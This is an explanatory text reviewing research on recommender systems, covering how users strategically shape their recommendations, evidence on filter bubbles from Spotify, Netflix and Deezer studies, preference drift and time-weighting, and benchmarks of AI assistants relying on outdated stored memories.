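People who know that a recommender is recording them may change their behaviour to influence it. Suppose a song comes on that Ruth likes, and hearing it is worth +1 to her. She believes that if she listens to the end, the service will play ten similar songs over the next week, each worth 0.2 less to her than what she would otherwise hear. Listening would be worth 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1 overall, so she skips the song. The service records the skip and lowers its estimate of how much she likes such songs.

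In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way by building a music player and having 750 people use it. They told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences. Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, participants read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The player didn't adapt its songs to them, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in what it played.

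In an experiment by Cen and colleagues, participants who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which Cen and colleagues take as evidence that people were trying to improve what they would get. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they also did this on real platforms. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them.

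Actions people take to influence their recommendations, such as liking a song, are poor evidence of ordinary taste because they depend on what people believe about the algorithm. If a rumour spreads that likes no longer affect recommendations, the number of likes may fall even though everyone enjoys the same songs as before. For the same reason, data a platform collects under one algorithm may not show how its users would behave under another.

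A strategic action can still be informative. When Ruth skips the song, she misleads the service about whether she enjoys it but correctly signals that she doesn't want a week of similar ones. That signal may be closer to her reflective preference than an ordinary click would be. But in the log, this skip looks the same as one made out of dislike.

Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 American users in May 2025 and found similar habits. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to influence their own recommendations, and 62 had deliberately avoided interacting. Thirty-two had done one or the other to influence what other people saw. One person described liking, sharing, commenting on and saving a stranger's fundraising video to help it spread. A recommender could easily treat this as a strong interest in fundraising videos. Not all such actions are misleading, though. Of the 20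 people who had interacted with content to promote it to others, 16 mentioned helping sources they liked or morally supported.

The sample was small and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Its members may know more about algorithms than most people. The headline questions asked whether people had ever done these things, so the survey shows that the behaviour exists, but not what share of clicks it accounts for.

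Misleading signals can sometimes improve recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues extend their model to a group of mainstream users who deliberately rate a niche item highly even though they don't care about it. Under the right conditions, this gives the system enough information to recommend the item to the people who do want it. The group's ratings must be high enough to register with the system but lower than those they give their own favourites, or the system will start recommending the item to them too. A platform that values total engagement also gains, even when the users intend their ratings as a protest.

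The researchers tested the idea with records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a language model to pick, from four young-adult books, the two that a reader had added to their shelf. The model usually did well, but it tended to choose popular books over niche ones. When the alternatives came from popular authors, it picked a book by Matthew Crow for only one of the 15 test readers who had shelved it. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of the readers who liked the most popular books also added one of ten niche books to their shelves. After retraining, the model picked Crow's book for all 15.

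That figure covers only readers who wanted the book, so a model that recommended it to everybody would score just as well. The researchers report that overall accuracy barely fell, but this isn't very reassuring if the ten books seldom appeared among the choices in the general test. A better check would be how often the model recommended Crow's book to readers who hadn't shelved it. Most campaigns also couldn't hope for anything near 80% participation, although the researchers expect that smaller groups would still have an effect.

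## Does prediction from history narrow what people discover?

Eli Pariser gave this fear its best-known name in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He warned that personalization would surround each of us with "a unique universe of information", feed us our own ideas and leave less room for chance encounters. If he was right, Ruth's music service, besides underestimating how much she likes folk, keeps her from discovering music she would have loved, and she won't notice the loss because she has never heard of those songs.

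In simulations, feedback loops can narrow what users consume. Researchers have also looked for this narrowing among real listeners and viewers, but their results often seem to conflict.

### Three meanings of "filter bubble"

Some of the disagreement is about words. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, analysed 40 empirical studies and found that researchers used the term for three different things:

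- Narrow exposure, where the system shows a user a limited range of items. If Ruth's home page contains nothing but jazz, she is in this kind of bubble whatever she plays.
- Narrowing behaviour, where the range of things she plays, clicks or buys shrinks.
- Reinforced preference, where her tastes or opinions become stronger or more fixed.

Exposure, behaviour and taste can narrow separately. If Ruth ignores the jazz page and searches for folk, her exposure is narrow but her behaviour isn't. Or she might play jazz for a month because the page offers nothing else, and still like folk as much as ever.

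Albert and colleagues chose their 40 studies to cover a variety of approaches, so the studies don't show how common each meaning is. They noticed that researchers nearly always treated the recommender's algorithm as the main cause and much less often examined the interface, the catalogue or the people who edit the page. Many of the studies also modelled only one exchange between user and system, although a bubble can tighten only over repeated exchanges.

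### One listener and the whole audience

We also need to know whose diversity a study measured. Suppose four people each play two podcasts a week. One service shows everyone the same popular programmes, while another predicts what each person will like.

| Listener | Popular programmes | Personalised suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | comedy, news | cycling, cycling |
| Omar | comedy, news | celebrities, celebrities |
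| Mei | comedy, news | history, history |
| Paul | comedy, news | comedy, comedy |

With personalised suggestions, each person hears about one subject instead of two, so individual diversity falls. But the group covers four subjects instead of two, so aggregate diversity rises.

A recommender can also make each person's consumption more varied while the group as a whole consumes fewer different items. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine four people who each consume a different item until a recommender leads them all to consume the same two. Holtz and colleagues write that researchers argued in many earlier studies that recommenders have this effect.

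Pariser's worry about chance encounters concerns individual diversity. Aggregate diversity matters more to a musician who wants to know whether anyone will hear her songs. The phrase "reduce diversity" in a headline about recommendations could refer to either.

### Podcasts for people who had never played one

Some of the best evidence of narrowing comes from an experiment that Holtz and colleagues ran on Spotify in spring 2019. The 852,937 participants were paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks, Spotify put a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. About half of the users saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music history and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

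Personalised suggestions raised the average number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

To measure individual diversity, the researchers divided each person's listening among Spotify's 13 podcast categories and calculated its Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(the sum over categories of s × ln s)

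Here, s is the share of Ruth's listening that goes to a category. If she plays only comedy, her entropy is 0. If she divides her time equally between comedy and news, it is 0.69, and it rises if she adds more categories.

Among people who played at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. Aggregate diversity, measured by how much listeners' mixes of categories differed from the average mix, was 6.0% higher.

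Holtz and colleagues warn that the 11.5% figure does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the personalised shelf attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, and these newcomers may have had narrower interests. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found a fall of 11.3%. This estimate depends on assumptions about who those people were, since nobody can observe what a person would have done with the other shelf, but it suggests that newcomers don't explain the result.

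Individual diversity rose by 21.2% across everyone in the experiment, even though it was 11.5% lower among those who listened to podcasts. Someone who plays no podcasts scores 0, so attracting more listeners raises the average. The number of listeners grew by 36%, and 1.36 × 0.885 is about 1.20, which accounts for nearly all of the rise. Personalised suggestions led more people to discover podcasts, but those who listened covered fewer categories.

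The measure also depends on how podcasters label their programmes. The researchers divided each stream equally among a podcast's categories, so someone who plays a single programme with four labels scores 1.39, twice the score of someone who plays one comedy programme and one news programme. If popular podcasts usually have more labels, part of the fall in diversity comes from the labelling. Holtz and colleagues could not determine the size of that part, though they argue that people who hear programmes with fewer labels probably do hear less varied content.

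The experiment provides little evidence about the feedback loop. The suggestions stayed the same for the whole two weeks, and the shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed any podcast. The results therefore show how predictions affected newcomers' first choices. A system trained on those choices for years might narrow what users choose much more, or might lead to history recommendations for a cycling fan who also likes history.

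There was little sign that people's preferences had changed, since the effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended and in some cases disappeared. During the experiment, individual diversity was 17.7% lower for podcasts people played from the home page and 3.3% lower for those they played from other parts of the app. The researchers think the suggestions may have influenced what people looked for on their own. But if Ruth finds a cycling podcast on the shelf and later plays the next episode from her library, that would produce the same pattern even if what she looks for hasn't changed.

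### Songs people choose and songs Spotify chooses

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compared recommended music with the music people picked for themselves. It used data on about 70 billion plays from July 2019 and concentrated on paying subscribers.

Their measure accounts for how similar songs are. Spotify represents each song with a list of 40 numbers, and songs that people often put in the same playlists get similar lists. The researchers treat each list as an arrow, average the arrows of all the songs a user played, and calculate how closely each song's arrow points in the average direction. A lower score means greater diversity. If Ruth plays only one style of jazz, her score is close to 1. If she divides her time equally between two songs whose arrows are at right angles, it is 0.71. Entropy would give the same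 result for two nearly identical songs as for a jazz standard and a sea shanty, if she played both equally often.

Anderson and colleagues calculated two diversity scores for each user. One covered "organic" listening, such as searches and the user's own playlists. The other covered "programmed" listening, such as personalised playlists and radio stations. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less diverse.

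As the researchers acknowledge, this difference doesn't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's listening. Ruth may start a radio station from a jazz song because she wants similar music while she cooks, then search for something different when she feels adventurous. The programmed category also includes charts and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors, so not all of it is predicted from her history.

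Anderson and colleagues then compared people whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 with those whose listening became less diverse. People who diversified relied relatively more on their own playlists and less on programmed listening. The researchers describe this as a shift away from algorithmic recommendations.

Nobody assigned these users to change how they listened, so the result is only a correlation. Suppose Ruth joins a choir. She might start looking up choral music, which would broaden her listening and reduce the share that comes from recommendations, even if recommendations had never narrowed what she heard. The reported comparison also seems to use only plays from July 2019. If so, it shows that the two groups had different habits by then, but not how much either group had changed its use of recommendations.

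Another possibility is that people with narrow tastes use recommendations more because the recommendations suit them better. An experiment by the same researchers gives this some support. When they randomly varied how Spotify ranked its suggestions, ranking by predicted relevance made much more difference for people with narrow tastes than for people with broad ones.

Listeners' diversity scores were fairly stable. Users' scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores the following month and 0.56 with their scores a year later. But the scores rank each user against others who listen about as much, so they would not change if everyone's listening narrowed by the same amount. Their stability therefore does not rule out a steady narrowing across all users.

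Spotify users with broad tastes were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than users with narrower tastes who listened about equally often. If variety helps to keep people subscribed, a service that narrows their listening to get more plays now could lose customers later. But people who love music may both listen widely and keep paying, in which case pushing variety on everyone else would not make them stay.

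*Follow the guides* (Moussallam, 2021) analysed a year of complete listening histories from about 9,000 users of Deezer, a French music service, and separated editors' playlists from algorithmic recommendations. The two could have opposite effects on the diversity of a user's listening, and the direction of each effect depended on the type of user. Moussallam therefore prefers the term "filter niches" and says that no single answer covers everyone.

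In *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*, Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) studied the artists that about 50,000 Deezer users played. They found that conclusions about how algorithms affect variety could change markedly depending on whether they looked within single listening sessions, across sessions or across different ways of using the service. Overall, their results suggest that algorithms may introduce people to more new music than they find for themselves, but that this new music is less varied.

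In an invented example, Ruth's recommendations might bring her ten new artists in a month, all Scandinavian jazz trios. On her own, she might find just a folk singer, a rapper and a choir. A researcher who counted the new artists would say that the algorithm helped her discover more, while one who measured how different they were would say that it narrowed her listening. Pariser's chance encounters are probably more like finding the choir than finding a tenth jazz trio. The Deezer studies followed what people chose to do, so they have the same trouble establishing cause and effect as the Spotify analysis.

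### What happens to hits when predictions improve?

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated what people would watch if Netflix used a different recommender. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to data from two million American users and about 7,000 titles, then simulated three replacements. The table shows how each would differ from the current system, with engagement defined as the chance that someone plays anything on a given day.

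| Simulated replacement | Engagement | Concentration (HHI) | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Matrix factorization, which Netflix relied on about ten years ago, is the kind of u·v calculation described earlier. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every title's share of viewing. A higher index means that viewing is more concentrated in a few titles, so aggregate diversity is lower. If four titles have equal shares, the index is 0.25. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.52.

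In the simulation, if Netflix showed everyone the most popular titles, it would lose viewers, and viewing would concentrate on fewer titles. The Gini coefficient would hardly change, because viewing would be spread fairly evenly within a small group of hits. A researcher who reported only that coefficient would conclude that dropping personalization made almost no difference to diversity.

These losses are predictions from a model, which the researchers tested in a five-week experiment that showed users more of some kinds of title and less of others. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. That is encouraging, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change than the experiment's modest changes to a familiar page. The researchers also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, so a better version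 might produce smaller losses.

The figures also don't measure how varied each person's viewing is. If Ruth watched only crime dramas and Omar only romances, Netflix could still have low concentration overall.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix's engineers released. None of the changes was designed to promote less popular titles.

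With the improved recommender, the concentration of recommendations fell by 5.7%, but the concentration of viewing fell by only 1.2%. Viewing moved from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained hardly any.

The researchers explain this with a simple model in which the recommender shows a hit when it can't tell what someone would like best. Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, 50 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular title and 20 a niche one. At first, the system identifies the right title for 60% of the viewers who would prefer a moderately popular one and 20% of those who would prefer a niche one, and shows everyone else a hit. After an improvement, those rates rise to 80% and 25%.

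| Recommended title | Viewers before | Viewers after |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 78 | 71 |
| Moderately popular | 18 | 24 |
| Niche | 4 | 5 |

Niche titles gain little in this example because few people would choose them first and the system has too little data to find those people. The model can't prove that moderately popular titles will gain most, because that is one of its assumptions. Aridor and colleagues expect this pattern on mature services that already recommend their most popular titles reliably. A new service with little data might behave differently.

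The experiment also provides a little evidence about individuals. The number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%, while total plays rose by 0.6%. Better prediction therefore didn't confine people to fewer titles, at least over 60 days, though the titles could still have been similar, such as twelve Nordic crime series. The extra plays may have been less rewarding. People gave more thumbs-up ratings in total, but to a slightly smaller share of what they watched. The researchers think this is partly because people started some titles they would otherwise have skipped.

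Both groups in this experiment received personalised recommendations, so it can't show whether personalisation narrows viewing compared with no personalisation. But it is evidence against the idea that better predictions must lead everyone to the same hits. All the researchers worked at Netflix, which has an interest in that conclusion.

### Narrower than what?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what researchers compared recommendations with.

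| Study | Compared with | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Popular podcasts | Lower | Higher |
| Zielnicki and colleagues (simulation) | Popular titles | Not reported | Higher |
| Aridor and colleagues | A slightly older recommender | More titles per person | Higher |
| Anderson and colleagues | The user's own choices | Lower | Not reported |

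The Spotify podcast experiment and the Netflix simulation both compared personalization with popular items, and both found that personalization increased aggregate diversity. Only the podcast experiment measured individual diversity, which fell. The results seem to conflict if they are summarized as "reduced diversity" and "increased diversity" without saying which kind. A list of bestsellers can offer each person variety, since it might contain comedy, news and true crime, but there is little diversity across the audience because everyone gets the same list.

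Holtz and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) that made a different comparison, between having a recommender and having none. Introducing the recommender left individual diversity unchanged or increased it, but aggregate diversity fell. The Amazon simulations gave similar results, and the same explanation may apply here: people left to themselves often return to a few favourites.

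Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across products, while Holtz and colleagues measured how listening was spread across categories. If a customer buys five different thrillers instead of five copies of one, their purchases become more diverse by product but not by category. The algorithms and settings also differed, and no study has varied these factors one at a time to see which matters most.

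Huang (2025) reports an experiment with more than 2.1 million users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media app, that compared content shared by friends with content selected by an algorithm. Friends exposed people to more novel content, but people engaged with novel content significantly more when the algorithm had selected it. Which did more for discovery therefore depends on whether discovery is measured by exposure or by behaviour.

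Comparing a user with her own past can also mislead, because people may narrow their viewing on their own as they use up the obvious choices or settle into favourites. Suppose Ruth follows a film site's recommendations and watches eight genres in her first year and six in her second. If similar users who ignored the recommendations went from eight genres to five, the recommendations may not have caused her narrowing. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues found that users of the film site MovieLens who took its recommendations narrowed less over time than users who ignored them. But MovieLens users decided for themselves whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with.

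*Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) uses French survey data on music, films and television to compare people who use streaming platforms with people who don't, matched on background characteristics. It reports evidence against the filter-bubble thesis, with a much larger effect for television than for music or films. It also finds that platforms widened the gap between social groups in how varied their consumption was, which an average for the whole population would hide.

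Matching can only allow for differences that a survey records. Keen television viewers may be more likely both to pay for streaming and to watch many kinds of programme. Streaming gives people a far larger catalogue as well as recommendations. Coavoux and Aussant suggest that technology may affect culture mainly by changing what the market offers, so their results don't isolate the effect of prediction from history.

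The right comparison depends on the decision. A platform with thousands of titles has to fill its first page, and if it stopped personalizing, it would most likely show bestsellers or an editor's picks. For that decision, the Spotify podcast experiment is the most relevant evidence on individual diversity, and it suggests that personalization modestly narrows what newcomers listen to. Ruth is instead choosing between starting a radio station and searching for music herself. The Spotify and Deezer analyses suggest that searching will usually lead her to a wider range of music, though it may bring her fewer new artists.

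None of these experiments tests Pariser's idea in its strongest form, in which a system learns from a person for years and gradually narrows what she sees. The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days and the podcast experiment two weeks. The observational studies cover longer periods but can't isolate the effect of recommendations. A platform could test the idea by giving a random group of new users unpersonalised recommendations for several years, but it would probably lose some of those users, and the ones who stayed would no longer be a fair comparison.

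### From narrower feeds to changed opinions

Pariser also feared that personalization would indoctrinate people with their own ideas. Evidence of narrower listening or viewing does little to show that personalization reinforces people's existing preferences. Holtz and colleagues suggest that their findings might extend to political slant, but they didn't test this. A variety of categories also doesn't guarantee a variety of opinions, since Ruth could listen to podcasts about news, history and business whose presenters all vote the same way.

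In 2025 Liu, Hu and colleagues reported four experiments with just under 9,000 participants, who used a video site that looked like YouTube. The researchers altered real YouTube recommendations so that some people got a politically slanted selection and others a balanced one. This had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy. Because the exposure was short, the result is stronger evidence against a slanted feed changing opinions quickly than against it changing them gradually over years.

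In the seven-week experiment on X mentioned earlier, the platform's algorithm moved users towards more conservative positions, which is some reason not to dismiss the effect of feeds altogether. But this differs from the filter bubble Pariser predicted, which should move left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, based on their own histories. A general shift in one direction could come from what the algorithm promotes to everyone.

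## What happens when the user changes and the record does not?

For a week, Ruth's music service records no jazz and a great deal of folk. Suppose someone chose every one of those songs freely and enjoyed it, so the log has none of the faults described so far. The service still has to predict what Ruth will want next month, and at least four different things could have happened:

- Her taste has moved to folk for good.
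- She is choosing songs for a friend's wedding on Saturday, and will then go back to jazz.
- She has played so much jazz lately that she is tired of it, but she will want it again in a few weeks.
- Her flatmate has been using the account.

If Ruth's taste has changed, the service should adjust its suggestions to match. If she is planning music for a wedding, it should suggest folk until Saturday and then disregard the whole week's listening. If she is tired of jazz, it should stop suggesting jazz for a while and bring it back later. If the flatmate chose the songs, they should not count towards Ruth's profile.

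A new taste, a wedding and a passing weariness of jazz are all forms of preference drift, meaning a change over time in what a person wants. The flatmate's listening is not, because nobody's preferences have changed. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (2018) argued that a good model should tell different types of drift apart and treat each separately. (A habit that outlasts a want, like Ruth's biscuit order, is harder still to spot, since the log doesn't change at all.)

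### How much of the drift comes from users?

A recommender that is never retrained gets worse at predicting what people do. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study from Spotify, followed about 10,000 listeners between 2015 and 2025. The researchers trained a model on data up to the start of 2022 and tested it every six months. Without new data, it fell steadily behind a copy that they kept retraining on all the data. Retraining on a random fifth of the new data closed 38% of that gap after one year and 42% after three. Retraining on data chosen to resemble recent listening closed 72% and 78%.

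This gap doesn't measure how much people changed their minds. The paper also attributes drift to the seasons, new releases and whether people are listening at home or on the way to work. If Ruth loves each new album by the same trio, her taste is stable, but a model with no data on the latest album can't predict that she will play it.

The audience can change too. In the video data that *SAGE-PAIR* (2026) examined, only 48.8% of one day's users had also appeared the day before, while the mix of broad categories stayed fairly stable. A model on such a platform could lose accuracy overnight even if no viewer's taste had changed.

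*MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift for each person using Amazon reviews. It looks at how much the categories of products they reviewed changed from one period to the next, how much their average rating moved, and what share of the items were new to them. Its model ranked items better than its rivals for people with a lot of drift and for people with very little, but another model did better on every measure for the half of users in between. The researchers suggest that their model suits people whose taste moves steadily in one direction and may do badly with people who go back and forth, but they haven't tested this.

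### Tired of jazz, stocked up on coffee

Satiation is a temporary loss of appetite for something after repeated exposure. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) represent it as enjoyment that falls as a person keeps consuming the same thing and recovers when they take a break. They note that recommenders seldom allow for this and mostly treat preferences as fixed.

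Suppose an evening of jazz is worth 10 to Ruth if she had none the night before and 4 if she did, while an evening of folk is always worth 6. A service that alternates between the two gives her an average of 8 per evening. A service that assumes fixed preferences might play jazz every night, estimate its value at about 4, and switch permanently to folk, which gives her 6. It would then collect no data showing that her appetite for jazz had come back.

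Repetition can also make people like something more. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites an analysis of 81 articles on repeated exposure, in which liking typically rose at first and then fell. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports that the probability of streaming a newly released album rose over the first few exposures and then declined, whereas for classic rock it only declined. One plausible reason is that most listeners already knew the classic rock and were past the peak.

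*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) varied the order of recommendations and found that people's average response to three categories of content differed between two sequences. The researchers conclude that preferences aren't fixed even over a short time. They used a significance level of 0.1, which is looser than the customary 0.05, and they list satiation as one of several possible causes.

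In shops, the equivalent of satiation is a need the customer has just met. Ruth buys coffee every week, so her record predicts another purchase, but not the day after she bought some. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) prompts a language model to predict repeat purchases and warns it about this conflict between how often someone buys a product and how recently they bought it.

How to interpret a past purchase depends on the product. *Time-Interval-Aware Disentangled Expert Modeling for Next-Basket Recommendation* (2026) found that customers bought more than 40% of grocery items again. Repeat purchases made up a much smaller share of baskets of beauty, sports and home products. It therefore makes sense to offer coffee again a week after someone buys it, but it may make sense to stop showing tents to someone who has bought one.

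### Several people, one profile

Ratings alone can reveal that several people share an account. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) applied a statistical test to about 54,000 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each and identified 4,072 of them, or 7.5%, as shared. The test flagged only accounts it could identify with high confidence, so the true share was probably higher. The researchers warn that recommendations for a combined account may suit none of its users. If Ruth watches nature documentaries and her flatmate watches horror films, a service that averages their tastes might suggest a gruesome nature documentary that neither wants to watch.

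Many services now offer a separate profile for each person, but this works only if people keep to their own. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) describes one streaming account with at least nine users. People who shared an account to split the cost often left, and others, sometimes strangers to the owner, replaced them. Anyone who took over an existing profile would start with somebody else's history.

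The usual remedy for a shared account, according to *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019), is to identify the separate users and then make recommendations for each. One method assumes that different people watch at different times. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) prompts a language model to consider whether the device is shared when one account shows signs of several types of user. But Ruth alone might watch documentaries on weekday evenings and horror films on Saturdays, and a system that treated her as two users would base each recommendation on only part of her history.

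### How quickly should a system forget?

Collaborative filtering has allowed for changing tastes since at least 2009, when Yehuda Koren published a model in which they vary over time. A simpler method gives older behaviour less weight:

weight = 0.5^(age/half-life)

With a half-life of 30 days, an order from a month ago counts half as much as one from today, and an order from two months ago counts a quarter as much.

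Suppose Omar orders one meal a day from a delivery app. He orders meat for 200 days, becomes a vegetarian, then orders vegetarian meals for 20 days. Ruth uses an online shop once a day. After 200 days of ordinary shopping, she spends a week looking only for a present for her nephew, then goes back to normal. The table shows what share of each profile comes from the new behaviour.

| New behaviour | No weighting | 30-day half-life | 7-day half-life |
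|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's diet, after 20 days | 9% | 37% | 86% |
| Ruth's gift, at the end of the week | 3% | 15% | 50% |
| Ruth's gift, four weeks later | 3% | 8% | 3% |

Without weighting, Omar's app would keep filling his screen with meat for months. A 7-day half-life fixes that but makes toys half of Ruth's profile. A 30-day half-life limits toys to 15% but leaves Omar's profile mostly meat after almost three weeks. From about 16 days after the gift week, though, toys make up less of Ruth's profile with the 7-day half-life than with the 30-day one.

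Changing the half-life would not solve the problem. When a new behaviour follows a long record of something else, its share of the profile after n days is roughly 1 − 0.5^(n/half-life), regardless of why the behaviour changed. On the seventh day, Omar's diet makes up the same share of his profile as Ruth's gift does of hers, whatever half-life the designer picks.

Real systems vary widely in how quickly they discount old behaviour. *Ocean4Rec* (2026), which reorders titles for a video-on-demand service, uses this formula with a half-life of 90 days and ignores anything older than 90 days. Omar's diet would make up 29% of such a profile. In *MemRec* (2026), a language model wrote the rules. For books, it chose a rate equivalent to a half-life of about a year, on the grounds that tastes in books are stable. For films and television, it chose a half-life of 39 days, but the discount applies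 only after 60 days. Read literally, that rule gives a film full weight on day 60 and a third of that on day 61.

*Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) describes this trade-off as stability (holding on to old patterns) versus plasticity (adapting to new ones). New data usually helps. *RaSeRec* (2024) found that withholding the most recent 10 to 30% of people's behaviour generally made recommendations worse, but in a few cases it didn't, because datasets differ in how much the distant past matters.

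A system can also keep the old record in less detail. According to *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao average more than 37,000 recorded actions each. The app's recommender groups actions from the past month by day, those from the rest of the past year by month, and earlier ones by year. A language model then uses this summary to describe the user's current interests.

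Another option is to wait for more evidence. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers, compares a reader's long-term topics with recent ones and assigns one of four states: stable, observing, shifting or recovered. A new topic stays under observation until the reader has selected it repeatedly or shown interest in other ways; a single click is never enough. The system also limits how much a topic's weight can change in one round. This approach would protect Ruth's profile from the birthday present, but it would also delay Omar's vegetarian menu.

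A system that adapts quickly when a user's tastes change can also respond to what looks like a whim. *Learning from Atypical Behavior* (2022) gives the example of a film viewer who usually preferred comedies and dramas but had recently watched several war films. The paper's system put six war films in its top 20, while the older systems included no more than two. The example shows that the new system reacts faster, but not that this viewer wanted six more war films.

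Either case would be easy to settle if the user could say "I've gone vegetarian" or "this is for my nephew". *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes a profile in plain words that people could edit after a big life change, though this is an untested hypothesis. The wording of a request can also show which part of the record matters. Some sample requests in *SocialPersona* (2026) are for things that fit what the user has "liked for a while", and others are for things they have "been into lately".

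### When the user has told the assistant

An AI assistant ought to do better because people talk to it, but they seldom tell it that something it has stored is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user has broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that keeps planning daily bike rides is relying on a stale memory, a stored fact that was once true of the user and no longer is.

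The benchmark contains 400 scenarios of this sort. In half of them, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another. The researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and tested each system in three ways:

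- Recognising the change: does the user still commute by bike?
- Resisting a false premise: since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Adapting advice: can you suggest a commute for this week?

The table shows the share of satisfactory answers, averaged over the two halves. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems built around GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that scored 8.7% overall without them. CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype.

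| System | Recognises change | Resists premise | Adapts advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions about the change itself, but ranked the old information first 88% of the time and the new information first only 5% of the time. When a new message arrived, the system usually found the old memory it contradicted, but classified only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update. The old and new facts then both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

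When a new message arrives, CUPMem marks each old memory as still valid, out of date, replaced or uncertain. This explains its high scores for recognising changes and rejecting outdated premises. But it adapted its advice to the change in only 37.5% of cases, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without a memory system.

The scores for resisting a premise probably make the models look worse than they are. If Ruth says today that she rides every day, that is newer evidence than last month's broken leg, so an assistant that believes her is not obviously wrong. She might also want to maintain the bike while her leg heals. In another scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark treats this as a sign that they have moved away, but they might be on holiday. Even the broken leg is temporary, so an assistant should suspend the memory of cycling rather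 than delete it.

Language models invented the benchmark's users and wrote their conversations, which human experts then reviewed and edited. Every scenario contains a change, so an assistant that always treated its memories as suspect would lose no marks for it. The benchmark also can't show how often stored memories about real people become outdated, or how clearly those people hint at the change. Invented users' preferences may also be more stable than real people's. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that recommenders didn't lose accuracy as their training data aged, although recommenders for people normally do.

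### Why old information wins

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to see why the models use outdated information. They call this error "stale binding", in which the model answers about the right thing but gives a value that is no longer current. For example, if Ruth's preferred meals changed from gluten-free to Mediterranean, answering "gluten-free" would be stale binding, whereas "jazz" would be a different mistake because it isn't about meals.

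In a simple test, they repeatedly reassigned one value among unrelated lines and asked for the latest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave an old value in 331 of its 333 wrong answers. It was almost perfect on equally long texts without the reassignments, so length was not the main difficulty.

When the models answered with an old preference, the current one was still available inside them. The researchers tested this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. On these dialogues, the probe gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with at most 6.4% when the researchers shuffled the labels as a control. A probe can't show whether the models used this information.

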